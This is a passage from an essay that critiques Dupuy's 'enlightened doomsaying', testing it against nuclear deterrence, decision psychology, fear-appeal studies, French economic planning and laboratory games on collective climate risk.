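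But under the rule, ε can be tiny only if people respond very strongly to very small chances. Dupuy complains that they don't, and that only a disaster they regard as certain will move them. People like that have a low *k*. With *k* = 0.1, for example, announcing a 50% chance of disaster lowers the real chance only from 90% to 84%, and the one correct forecast is about 78%. So if ε is an ordinary probability, a small residual danger is incompatible with people who react only to near-certainty.

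This may be why the climate article denies that the weight is a probability. It calls the catastrophe "altogether inevitable", since it has a place in the future, yet says it will not occur if people reason correctly. People would then be responding to its inevitability, and its small weight would not reassure them. This avoids the conflict, but it also leaves ε with no observable effect. A mayor can check whether a forecast of 16% is too high or too low, but Dupuy and Grinbaum give no way to find out whether a weight is 0.01 or 0.0001, or what difference it would make.

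### Nuclear deterrence

Dupuy developed the idea of the accident with nuclear weapons in mind. Each nuclear power threatens to destroy any other that attacks it, and the threat is supposed to ensure that nobody ever carries it out. *MAD Thinking* (Bryar, 2024), a review of two of Dupuy's books, sets out Dupuy's two reasons for thinking that ordinary strategic reasoning cannot explain how this works. First, the threat is not credible. A leader whose country has already lost part of its territory gains nothing by retaliating and getting the rest destroyed, so a rational enemy will not believe that she would retaliate. Second, perfect deterrence would defeat itself, because nobody fears a war that is certain never to happen.

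Dupuy answers that nuclear war must appear as fate, and that this fate must have the status of an accident. Until the future arrives, it includes both the war and its absence, and whichever one occurs will turn out to have been necessary. He thinks this is why deterrence has worked since 1945.

Strategists had already explained how the risk of an accident can deter an attack. In 1960 the American economist Thomas Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader may not be believed if she threatens to start a nuclear war deliberately, but she can credibly warn that a crisis may get out of hand, because neither side fully controls its forces once fighting begins. In 1983 McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, used the term "existential deterrence" for a similar idea. The existence of weapons that would survive a first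 strike deters an attacker, whatever either side says about using them, because nobody can be sure what would happen.

Suppose a government values a successful invasion at 1 and a nuclear war at -1,000. It should not invade if it thinks the invasion has more than about a 0.1% chance of leading to nuclear war. The defender's threat can therefore deter a government that considers nuclear war extremely unlikely, even if it would be irrational for the defender to carry out the threat. This answers Dupuy's first objection within branching time.

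It also answers the second, because the government is deterred by the chance of war if it invades, while Dupuy's ε is the chance that deterrence will fail. The two can differ widely. If everybody knows that an invasion would lead to nuclear war half the time, there may never be an invasion. Deterrence can then work perfectly for as long as people remember that risk, just as walkers keep back from an unfenced cliff even if nobody has ever fallen.

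Accidents matter in practice, because both sides' forces have come close to them. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed an exercise into the live warning system, and officers discovered the error within minutes by checking with the radar and satellite stations. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

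These cases support Dupuy's belief that the weight of an accident has not been zero, but they do not show that fear of accidents kept the peace. American newspapers reported the 1979 alarm almost at once, so it may have frightened people into greater care. But the public learned of Petrov's decision only in the 1990s, so the 1983 alarm increased the danger at the time without frightening anyone outside a small circle of Soviet officers.

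Petrov's case also counts against treating the war as inevitable. He later explained that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. An officer who was certain that war would come would have had less reason to doubt his screen. Jaspers warned that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, and his warning applies especially when someone may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

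We can't infer the size of the weight from the long peace, either. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had about a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one. At 0.1% a year, that chance would have been about 92%, only about twice as high. Dupuy describes ε as very weak, but even a weak danger adds up if it lasts indefinitely.

Bryar accepts Dupuy's explanation and argues that it leaves people free: if nuclear war is an accident, they remain able not to commit the error. He also quotes a version by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who wants people first to accept the catastrophe as their fate, then to look back from it for things they could have done differently and can still do today. This is sensible advice, and resembles how engineers imagine that a bridge has collapsed and ask why. But things people could have done differently are unrealised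 possibilities, which projected time excludes. Neither Bryar nor Žižek explains why people need to believe the catastrophe is fated in order to identify what they could do differently.

### The London police chief

Dupuy and Grinbaum give one example of someone who reasons as they recommend. In March 2004 Sir John Stevens, head of London's Metropolitan Police, said that his force had stopped terrorist attacks, but that there was "an inevitability" that some attack would get through. He added that his job was to make sure none did. He seems to have combined the two parts of enlightened doomsaying by treating the catastrophe as fated while working to avert it.

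Stevens's remark can also be read in a more ordinary way, as saying that an attack was inevitable in the long run but each particular attack was preventable. This requires no special view of time. Suppose the police face twenty plots and have a 95% chance of stopping each one. The chance that they stop all twenty is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one attack will probably succeed. As the number of plots grows, a successful attack becomes almost certain. Yet the police can still reasonably expect to stop any given plot, so it makes sense to try. The remark may also have served to prepare Londoners, and to protect the police from blame if they failed.

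On 7 July 2005, after Stevens had retired, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's underground trains and a bus. Dupuy and Grinbaum always allowed for an accident, so the attack doesn't refute their theory, but it does show that the theory rules out little. If London had stayed safe, the police chief's belief that an attack was inevitable would have looked like the reason, and when the bombs went off, they could count as the accident. Testing whether his attitude helped would require comparing police forces whose chiefs regard an attack as inevitable with similar forces whose chiefs regard it only as likely.

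### Dangers with no adversary

Dupuy moves easily from nuclear war to the climate, but fear has to work differently in the two cases. A deterrent has to frighten an adversary into doing nothing, which is often easy because a government that gives up an invasion is spared the burden of carrying it out. A flood forecast has to frighten the residents themselves into acting, and they bear the burden of doing so. Even if fear explains eighty years without nuclear war, that would therefore be weak evidence that fear could make people change how they live.

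The credibility problem is also different. An enemy may doubt that a leader would retaliate, because retaliation is a choice and would be a foolish one. Residents don't have to wonder whether a flood would be rational, because the water comes in if the rain falls and the levee is low. They may still disbelieve the mayor, but unlike an attacker, they have no strategic reason to.

An adversary also reacts to the precautions. If the police announce that they are guarding the underground, terrorists may target buses instead. The police then have to allow for both the public's and the terrorists' reactions to their forecast, and the terrorists' reaction may raise the danger in the same places where the public's has lowered it. A river may break through the weakest part of a levee, but it does not change course in response to a public warning.

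The largest difference is what happens when the danger disappears. Nuclear powers deter one another by means of the danger, so a government that relies on deterrence cannot remove every chance of war without giving up the threat. Dupuy's remark that "the very thing that threatens us may be our only salvation" fits deterrence but not the river, because if engineers diverted the river into another valley, the town would lose its fear of floods and be no worse off.

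A levee lies between these cases, because it protects the town only while the residents pay for repairs. They need to remember what would happen without the repairs, but they do not have to preserve a small chance of disaster as a reminder.

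## Why people know of a danger and do not believe it

Dupuy wants people to treat a disaster as fated because he thinks they cannot otherwise believe in it. Dupuy and Grinbaum trace this failure to three "cognitive barriers", or habits of mind that keep people from responding to a warning. People overvalue certainty, they avoid risks whose odds they do not know, and they cannot believe that the worst is going to happen. Experiments support the first two claims, at least for small bets. The third matters most to the argument, but Dupuy and Grinbaum have the least evidence for it.

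### The pull of certainty

Much of the evidence on certainty comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they offered gambles to three groups of people and showed each group only one of the choices below. One participant in ten, picked at random beforehand, played for real money.

| Choice | Smaller prize | Larger prize | Took the smaller | Took the larger |
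|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple choice (77 people) | $30 for sure | 80% chance of $45 | 78% | 22% |
| Two-stage game, with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage (85 people) | then $30 for sure | then 80% chance of $45 | 74% | 26% |
| Plain lottery (81 people) | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% | 58% |

Players of the two-stage game had to choose before it began. Since they had only a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, they were really choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45 (0.25 × 0.80). The plain lottery offered the same choice, yet most people chose the $30 option in the game and the $45 option in the lottery.

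In each choice, going for the larger prize lowered the chance of winning by a fifth. People minded this much more when the chance fell from 100% to 80% than when it fell from 25% to 20%. Tversky and Kahneman call this the certainty effect, which the French economist Maurice Allais had discovered in the early 1950s. The pseudo-certainty effect appeared in the two-stage game, where the $30 was sure only for players who reached the second stage, but people chose as if it were sure from the start.

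Dupuy and Grinbaum think the pseudo-certainty effect distorts the climate debate. People unwilling to sacrifice growth argue that a strong economy is sure to help if disaster comes. Their opponents answer that growth makes the disaster more likely. The river town would face a similar choice if some residents proposed keeping the 20 million euros as a relief fund. The fund is sure to help if the river floods, whereas the levee only makes a flood less likely. The fund may therefore look safer, even though it would cover only a twentieth of the damage. This is an analogy, and Dupuy and Grinbaum offer no evidence that voters reason this way.

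Certainty also makes losses look worse. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people about an epidemic, most found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80% chance of losing 100, although the gamble would kill 80 people on average. With both chances ten times smaller, respondents preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. This gives some support to Dupuy's idea that a certain catastrophe would move people more than a probable one. It may also help explain why people resist paying for prevention, since the cost of a levee is certain and the flood is not.

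In the same research, Tversky and Kahneman found that people generally give low probabilities too much weight, although their responses are erratic very close to zero. This counts against the idea that people dismiss a danger because it is unlikely. They also describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that would cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when told it worked in half of all cases. The mayor could use this result without saying anything false, by presenting the levee as complete protection against any flood that stays below its top.

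Dupuy and Grinbaum add that people are bad at handling probabilities. They cite a question that the American researchers Leda Cosmides and John Tooby asked about a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it wrongly gives 5% of healthy people a positive result. Most respondents said that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of being ill, but the right answer is about 2%. Most people solve the problem once they can count cases. Of 1,000 people tested, one is ill and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so only one positive result in 51 is correct.

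If people think best in frequencies, they will struggle with a one-off event, which has none. Forecasters can help by treating the event as one of many similar cases. A mayor can say that of 100 towns with the same river and levee, 26 would flood within thirty years, and climate modellers can count how many of their simulations end badly. These figures are only as good as the assumptions behind them, but they are easier to think about than a bare probability.

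### Unknown chances and untravelled branches

Evidence that people avoid unknown chances comes from an example by the American economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds seven white balls and seven black ones. Another also holds fourteen balls, but the player does not know how many are white. She picks an urn, bets on a colour and draws a ball. Under Savage's theory of subjective probability, she has no reason to avoid the unknown urn. If she suspects it holds more white balls than black, she can bet on white and expect to win more than half the time. If she has no suspicion either way, the two urns are equally good. Ellsberg put the choice to a group of leading economists, and many preferred the urn whose contents they knew.

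However, people do not always avoid unknown chances. *Decision under Conflict* (1989) summarises experiments suggesting that their choice depends on how competent they feel. People preferred betting on their own judgement to betting on a game of chance with matching odds when they knew the field well, but not when they felt ignorant of it. A farmer who has watched the river for forty years may therefore trust his own opinion over the hydrologists' 26%, however uncertain that opinion is.

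Ellsberg's players also have to bet, so their choices do not show what people do when they can do nothing. Dupuy and Grinbaum expect most people to do nothing when they must choose between a catastrophe and a dramatic change in their lives. They argue that people have no information or experience to go on and become paralysed. But leaving the levee alone is also a bet with unknown odds, so someone who dislikes such odds has a reason to build. The aversion could lead residents to build or to do nothing, depending on whether the river or the new levee seems more uncertain to them.

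Dupuy and Grinbaum also blame branching time. They quote the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who concluded in 1992 that people find it hard to give "full attention to each of several branches of an event tree". Computers search such trees easily, and experts present their findings in the same form, as sets of scenarios. Dupuy and Grinbaum think this partly explains why politicians and the public do not take in what experts tell them.

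Shafir and Tversky's results show that this weakness does not always prevent cooperation. They had students play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Only 3% cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, and 16% when they knew the other had cooperated. When they did not know, 37% cooperated. A student who thought through both cases would have seen that she would probably defect in either. Not thinking them through made students more willing to cooperate, as residents need to be when their town needs a levee.

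### Armero, and Fleming's principle

On 13 November 1985 the volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted in Colombia and melted part of its ice cap. Mudflows ran down the valleys, reached the town of Armero more than two hours later, and killed over 20,000 people. Some weeks before, scientists had drawn a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of the mud. Dupuy and Grinbaum take the disaster as evidence that people can know something without believing it.

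Armero's residents had time to reach higher ground that night, but nobody gave them a clear and timely order to leave. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who later reconstructed the events, concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to bear the cost of an early evacuation or a false alarm. Officials can act this way even when they fully believe an eruption is coming, because they do not know which day it will come and an empty town costs money every day. The residents may have doubted the danger because the officials did not act on it. Armero is therefore weak evidence that people are generally unable to believe in a danger they know about.

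David Fleming, an English researcher, proposed an "inverse principle of risk evaluation", according to which a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. If a solution would require a leap into a completely unknown way of life, the community flatly denies the risk. Dupuy and Grinbaum mention this principle and do not dispute it, but they look deeper for the main obstacle, in how people experience time before a catastrophe.

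Dupuy wants people to believe in the disaster first, so that they will look for a way to prevent it. If Fleming's principle is right, they have to see a way to prevent it before they can believe in it, so the mayor should show the residents her engineers' drawings before she tells them about the flood.

The history of the ozone layer fits Fleming's account. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to restrict the chemicals that damage the layer, although nobody had lived through its loss. They had to accept only a modest change, and manufacturers were already working on substitutes. A single case cannot establish the principle, but this one shows that people can act against an unprecedented disaster.

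### Explaining a failure before it happens

Anders's Noah asked his neighbours to look back on the flood as if it had already happened. The closest experiment is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which compared people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred with people who considered that it might occur. Collins reports in *The premortem* that those who imagined it as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it.

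The result became the basis for the premortem, an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein recommended to managers in 2007. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has failed and write down why. Klein cited the 1989 study as evidence that people become better at identifying reasons *correctly*, but Collins points out that Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons and did not assess their quality. Collins also calls the academic literature on the premortem thin.

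The exercise may still be useful, because even a longer list of poor reasons may contain one that the team had missed. But the team is only pretending to be certain, and everyone knows this. A team that believed its project was bound to fail would have no reason to start it. Mitchell and her colleagues measured how many explanations people gave. They did not find that people who imagine a certain failure pay more to prevent it, which is the evidence Dupuy needs.

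*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports studies in which the exercise reduced overconfidence, but people tended to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and gave less attention to their own skill and effort. Residents who imagine their streets under water might similarly blame a freak storm and overlook their own vote against the levee. That would be a particular problem for enlightened doomsaying, because people who regard a flood as fated already have a reason to think their own choices did not cause it.

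Imagining a danger may nevertheless help people believe in it. In many experiments, people who imagined or explained a hypothetical event judged it more likely afterwards. The mayor could therefore ask residents to explain how the town might have come to flood, which could make the flood more credible without announcing that it will happen.

Knowing an outcome has a similar effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias. People who learn an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, usually without noticing that the knowledge has influenced them. They may also settle on one cause and neglect other reasonable explanations. If Noah's neighbours could look back on the flood before it happened, they would find it easier to believe in, but they might prepare for only one kind of flood.

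### What frightening messages achieve

Jonas proposed a heuristics of fear, in which fear is meant to show people what they value. He knew that harm to people who are not yet born does not automatically frighten anyone, so he thought people had a duty to imagine it until they felt something. Dupuy and Grinbaum go further and suggest that this fear may be necessary for people to accept drastic measures. Experiments on frightening messages give some evidence about whether fear changes what people do, but they cannot settle whether it reveals what is valuable.

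Frightened people may defend themselves against the message instead of the danger. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that in 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described people who stopped paying attention, turned against whoever was warning them, or forgot and played down the threat. The last reaction looks much like the inability to believe that Dupuy describes. On this account, however, people dismiss the threat because it frightens them, so a more terrible image of the future could make them more likely to dismiss it.

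Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, later proposed a model of when this happens, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises. People who feel threatened also consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to control the danger. If they see no effective action they can take, they try to control their fear by avoiding the message, rejecting it or minimising the threat. So residents who fear the flood will pay for a levee if they trust the engineers, but may stop listening if they think no levee will hold. Witte's model describes individuals, but it leads to much the same conclusion as Fleming's principle does for communities.

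The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. It covered 248 samples with 27,372 participants and compared people who received a frightening message with a comparison group. The messages had a real but modest effect, averaging 0.29 standard deviations on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

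Frightening messages worked better if they also assured people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would help. Messages without this assurance had a weaker effect, but Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which they did harm. Very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. These results count against the strongest warnings about using fear, including the prediction that fear without reassurance will backfire.

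They do not show that people will act on a disaster they regard as fated. If a message does not assure people that the recommended action works, they can still suppose that it does, whereas a message that the disaster will come whatever they do denies it. The messages that stressed personal danger did not depend on certainty either. One that Tannenbaum and colleagues quote gave women a probability, that one in fourteen of them would develop breast cancer, and added, "You also run that risk!"

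Other findings make it harder to apply the average to large social changes. Frightening messages worked better when they recommended a single action, such as getting vaccinated, than a repeated one, such as exercising. They may therefore do more to persuade people to pay once for a levee than to drive less for thirty years. Tannenbaum and colleagues also note that researchers measured people's fear directly in only 71 of the 248 studies, so although the messages had an effect, it is less clear that fear produced it.

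Researchers still disagree about how to use this evidence. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics hold that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. The disagreement is easier to understand if one separates attitudes and intentions from behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw one without the frightening material.

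### Belief, support and effort in 63 countries

A large climate experiment measured these responses separately. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. Afterwards everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share climate information on social media. They could then complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers had a real tree planted for each page.

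The exercise most like a prophecy of doom showed people gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change. It raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, the largest gain of any exercise on any measure. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and it reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other exercises increased tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. One of several explanations they suggest is that vivid consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. This would be a case of learned helplessness, where people stop trying because they think nothing they do matters.

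People can be fatalistic in this psychological sense without accepting the idle argument. A resident may understand that a levee would keep the water out and still lose heart after hearing about the flood every day. This kind of fatalism is a separate danger for enlightened doomsaying, because correcting people's reasoning about fate may not remove it.

A gentler exercise raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Participants wrote a letter to a child close to them, to be read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. It worked for people with almost every level of prior belief. Like Noah, the writer looks back on the present from a later moment, but assumes that a child will be there to read the letter. Writers picture how someone they care about will judge them, without having to treat a catastrophe as settled. However, they also appeared to plant fewer trees,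 so the exercise does not solve the problem of effort.

The experiment raises a more basic problem for Dupuy. Participants rated statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity" on a scale up to 100, and average belief was already 85.7%. The most successful exercise, which made climate change feel closer, raised belief by only 2.3%. If these ratings measure belief, most people already believe in the danger, so a lack of belief cannot be the main reason they do too little about it.

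Dupuy could reply that agreeing with a statement in a survey is only what he calls knowledge. Bergson would also have agreed in 1913 that war was probable. The distinction is reasonable, but Dupuy then needs a way to recognise belief other than by whether people act. Otherwise his claim that people fail to act because they do not believe is true by definition. Suppose a resident refuses to pay for the levee but carries her piano upstairs every autumn. She believes the flood will come, so she must have another reason for not paying, perhaps that she expects her neighbours not to pay either.

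Knowledge sometimes fails to change behaviour, as Dupuy and Grinbaum claim. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, a practice that environmental agencies widely recommend, did not change their behaviour. But this does not show that disbelief was the cause, because people may have accepted the figure and thought the remedy was too expensive or too small to matter.

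### What a fixed future would change

Treating the flood as certain could counter the certainty effect. Residents now compare a sure loss of 20 million euros with a flood that may never come. If they regarded the flood as equally sure, they would compare a loss of 20 million with one of 400 million, and the levee would be an easy choice.

That comparison works only if the residents also think the levee will prevent the flood. Dupuy tells them that the catastrophe keeps a residual weight in the future whatever they do. Since people value removing a danger more than reducing it, this makes the levee less appealing. People facing a certain loss also tend to gamble to avoid it. The residents might pay for a levee, but they might also gamble on a cheap scheme that is unlikely to work.

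A fixed future could also help people who dislike unknown probabilities or get lost among scenarios, by giving them one definite flood to prepare for. Any sufficiently definite picture would do this, including an engineer's design flood, which nobody has to believe will happen. The advantage would disappear if residents rejected the mayor's picture outright because they felt they knew the river better than she did.

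Inability to believe is the barrier that predicting a fixed future could most easily create. If Fleming and Witte are right, people face a threat when they can see something effective to do about it. A prophet who insists that the flood is fated warns people of the threat but implies that they can't prevent it. If she adds that the levee will keep the water out, she gives them a remedy, but her warning becomes conditional and they no longer have a reason to regard the flood as fated. None of the experiments described here told people that a disaster was inevitable and then asked them to make sacrifices to prevent it, so we can only guess how they would respond to both messages together.

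People will see a shared project as an effective remedy only if they expect others to help. If the town has 10,000 residents, each has to contribute 2,000 euros, and one contribution alone will not hold back the river. If a resident doubts that her neighbours will pay, making her more afraid of the river will not reassure her.

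## Agreeing on one picture of the disaster

A resident may be willing to pay for the levee only if her neighbours do. She then needs to know what they expect as well as what the river may do. Dupuy and Grinbaum's method similarly requires decision-makers to share one image of the future. Once they have agreed on how to describe it, "all actors must take it as a given". Institutions already supply such images for ordinary purposes when they forecast tomorrow's traffic, next year's inflation or the likely winner of an election. People plan around these forecasts while knowing that their own plans will affect the outcome.

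Sir John Stevens, the London police chief, reasoned in roughly the recommended way, but alone. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that a few people who reason this way are still acting individually, not coordinating. Part of their reason is that the method calls for a "sufficiently" credible image, and each party starts with its own understanding of "credible" and "sufficiently". Only a process that everyone takes part in can bring these understandings together.

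People also have a practical reason to agree on one picture. Suppose everyone along the river treats a flood as fated, but each group pictures different damage. The farmers picture a lost harvest and build banks around their fields. The townspeople picture water in the streets and raise their levee. The farmers' banks keep water in the river that used to spread over the fields, so the flood is higher when it reaches the town, even though both groups have followed Dupuy's advice.

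This shows that groups need to fit their plans together, but not that everyone has to agree. Some people never will, because they profit from the present course. The town can build its levee if enough residents pay and the builders agree on its height, even if a tenth of the residents think it's a waste of money.

### Focal points and common knowledge

Dupuy and Grinbaum want the shared image to have the status of a "focal point", a term they leave undefined. The term comes from Thomas Schelling and means an option that people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people in Connecticut where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when he asked at what time, nearly all chose noon. The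 booth was no better for a meeting than many other places, but it stood out, and each person expected the other to notice that.

The two towns that needed matching flood pumps had no focal point. Both wanted to match, but even with perfect foresight they could not tell which type to buy. If type A had been the national standard, both could have chosen it without discussing it.

Convergence is easier when people have common knowledge, an idea that David Lewis analysed in a 1969 book on conventions. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the mayor sends every household a confidential letter with the engineers' figures. All the residents then know about the danger, but none knows what the neighbours have been told. If she reads out the same figures in the town square, each resident sees the others listening and learns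 that they know too, which may be what the residents were waiting for.

### The French plan

Dupuy's model is French planning under Pierre Massé, who became head of the planning office in 1959. It shows how an institution can produce a shared image of the future. Employers, trade unionists and civil servants met in commissions to discuss what each part of the economy could achieve over the next few years. Statisticians calculated what each industry would have to buy from the others if the economy grew at the proposed rate, and the government published the resulting plan. The government backed the plan with public investment, cheap credit and tax relief, but did not order private firms to follow it.

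A steelmaker will build a new furnace only if it expects carmakers to buy the steel, and carmakers will build new factories only if they expect to get that steel. If both expect stagnation, neither builds and the economy stagnates. If both read in the plan that car production will grow by a third, and each knows that the other has read it, both have a reason to build.

The example shows why the image in Guesnerie's formula must be desirable as well as credible. A credible forecast of stagnation could have fulfilled itself just as well.

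It is hard to say how much the plans achieved. The Fourth Plan, for 1962 to 1965, aimed for growth of about 5.5% a year, and the economy grew at roughly that rate. But West Germany, whose government rejected this kind of planning, also grew fast in the post-war decades. French firms may have invested simply because they could see demand rising, in which case growth would have matched the forecast without the plan.

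In 1962 Massé also set up a group to picture France in 1985, whose members included Bertrand de Jouvenel and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Planners and senior officials, Massé among them, wrote much of the literature on this kind of foresight. Andersson (2015) argues that their writings helped to create a state "myth" about foresight, and that few academics had studied it. Dupuy's model case is therefore better evidence of what the planners intended than of what they achieved.

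France abolished the planning office in 2006, somewhat hastily according to a report by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. A successor body now runs a project called "France 2035, France 2050", which it places in Massé's tradition. The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Pour une nouvelle planification à la française* (2026) explains the project by saying that people find it increasingly difficult to picture a common future and to turn their awareness of its challenges into lasting decisions.

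### Sharing a fear and sharing a plan

A feared future is easier to agree on than a desired one like Massé's. Jonas thought that people recognise what is bad more easily than what is good, and disagree about it less. For example, a town's residents can all agree that it should not be under water in thirty years, even if they would never agree on what it should look like by then.

A picture of the disaster is harder to share in other respects. When the economy grew as planned, firms had a reason to trust the next forecast, whereas every dry year gives the residents a reason to doubt the mayor. The steelmaker also hoped to profit from its own furnace, while a resident who pays for the levee gets back only a small part of the benefit. Finally, the plan gave each industry a figure to work towards, but residents cannot tell from a picture of flooded streets how high to build the levee or who should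 pay for it.

The residents therefore also need a picture of a future they want, showing the finished levee with everyone's contribution marked on it. Agreeing on the flood may bring them to the meeting, but they can't start building until they agree on the levee.

### A coordination problem and a free-rider problem

Whether a shared picture is enough depends on what each person gains by acting on it. Suppose two farms lie behind one riverbank, and a coming flood would cost each farmer €10,000. In the first version, each farmer can raise her half of the bank for €4,000, but the water gets in unless both halves are raised. In the second, each can dig a ditch for €4,000, and every ditch reduces each farm's damage by €3,000. The table gives one farmer's total cost, in thousands of euros.

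| | Both pay | Only she pays | Only her neighbour pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the bank | 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Digging ditches | 8 | 11 | 7 | 10 |

The bank is a coordination problem. If her neighbour pays, she should pay too, because her cost is then 4 rather than 10, but if her neighbour doesn't, paying would raise her cost to 14, so she should keep her money. Paying leaves her better off on average if she thinks her neighbour is more than 40% likely to pay, since at 40% her expected cost from paying is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 14 = 10, the same as from not paying. A public promise or a good focal point could easily raise her estimate above 40%.

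Digging the ditches is a free-rider problem, with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. A ditch costs the farmer who digs it 4 and saves her 3, whatever her neighbour does. Both farmers would be better off if both dug than if neither did, but neither gains by digging her own. They can share an accurate picture of the flood, and know that they share it, and still not dig. To get the ditches dug, they need an enforceable contract, a tax, or a neighbour who cares about more than her own costs.

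Enlightened doomsaying also faces a difficulty in the example of the bank, which has two stable outcomes, one in which both farmers pay and one in which neither does. A flood is part of the second outcome. If both farmers take the flood as given, and each knows that the other does, then each should expect the other not to pay, and both will keep their €4,000. Making the flood the focal point would then help to cause it. Dupuy and Grinbaum could reply that the farmers are meant to recoil from the picture together. But a farmer who expects her neighbour to recoil and pay no longer expects the flood, so she is acting on a shared picture of the finished bank.

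### Six players and a common fund

Economists and biologists have run games of this kind in the laboratory. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) divided players into groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without being able to talk to the others. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they had known from the start. The probability was 90%, 50% or 10%, with ten groups playing at each level.

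Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did so at 50%, and none did at 10%. The payoffs explain much of this, because only the groups facing a 90% risk had a clear financial reason to reach the target. A player who pays her fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If she pays nothing and the group fails, she keeps her €40 only if the group escapes the loss, so she ends up with €4 on average at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%.

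This result gives Dupuy some support, since players contributed most when the loss was nearly certain. But half of the groups facing that risk still missed the target, mostly by a small margin. Every player knew the target, the deadline and the danger, and knew that the others did too, but they had not agreed on who would pay.

Communication can produce that agreement. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a version by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and let the other three pay nothing. Once players could choose for themselves, the groups stayed close to this pattern. When players could also announce what they meant to contribute, the richer ones signalled that they would make up the difference, the poorer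 ones trusted them, and many more groups succeeded.

Players in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups, though committed free riders ignored these messages. Players who reach the target may still share the cost unfairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% game with starting sums from €20 to €60, and the poorer players carried an unfair share of the effort.

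### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all these games, players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to prevent the disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, tested what happens when they do not. Groups cooperated well when they knew this amount, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know the amount.

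Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied how much the players knew. Each condition had ten groups of ten players. A player could buy up to ten tokens at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every token bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, every player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. The table gives the success rates and what one more token is worth, on average, to its buyer once the group's total has reached the uncertain range.

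| Tokens needed | Groups that avoided the loss | Value of one more token to its buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% | €15.05 if it is the 150th |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% | about €1.55 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% | about €0.80 |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% | about €0.55 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% | about €0.20 |

The last column follows from the rules. If the threshold may lie anywhere between 100 and 200, one more token lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to a player who stands to lose €15. With the €0.05 she also gets, the token brings her €0.20, so she has no selfish reason to spend €1 on it. If the threshold lies within a range of ten, the same token lowers the chance by about ten points and is worth buying. A token stops being worth €1 to her when the range exceeds about 16 tokens, and success vanished at wider ranges.

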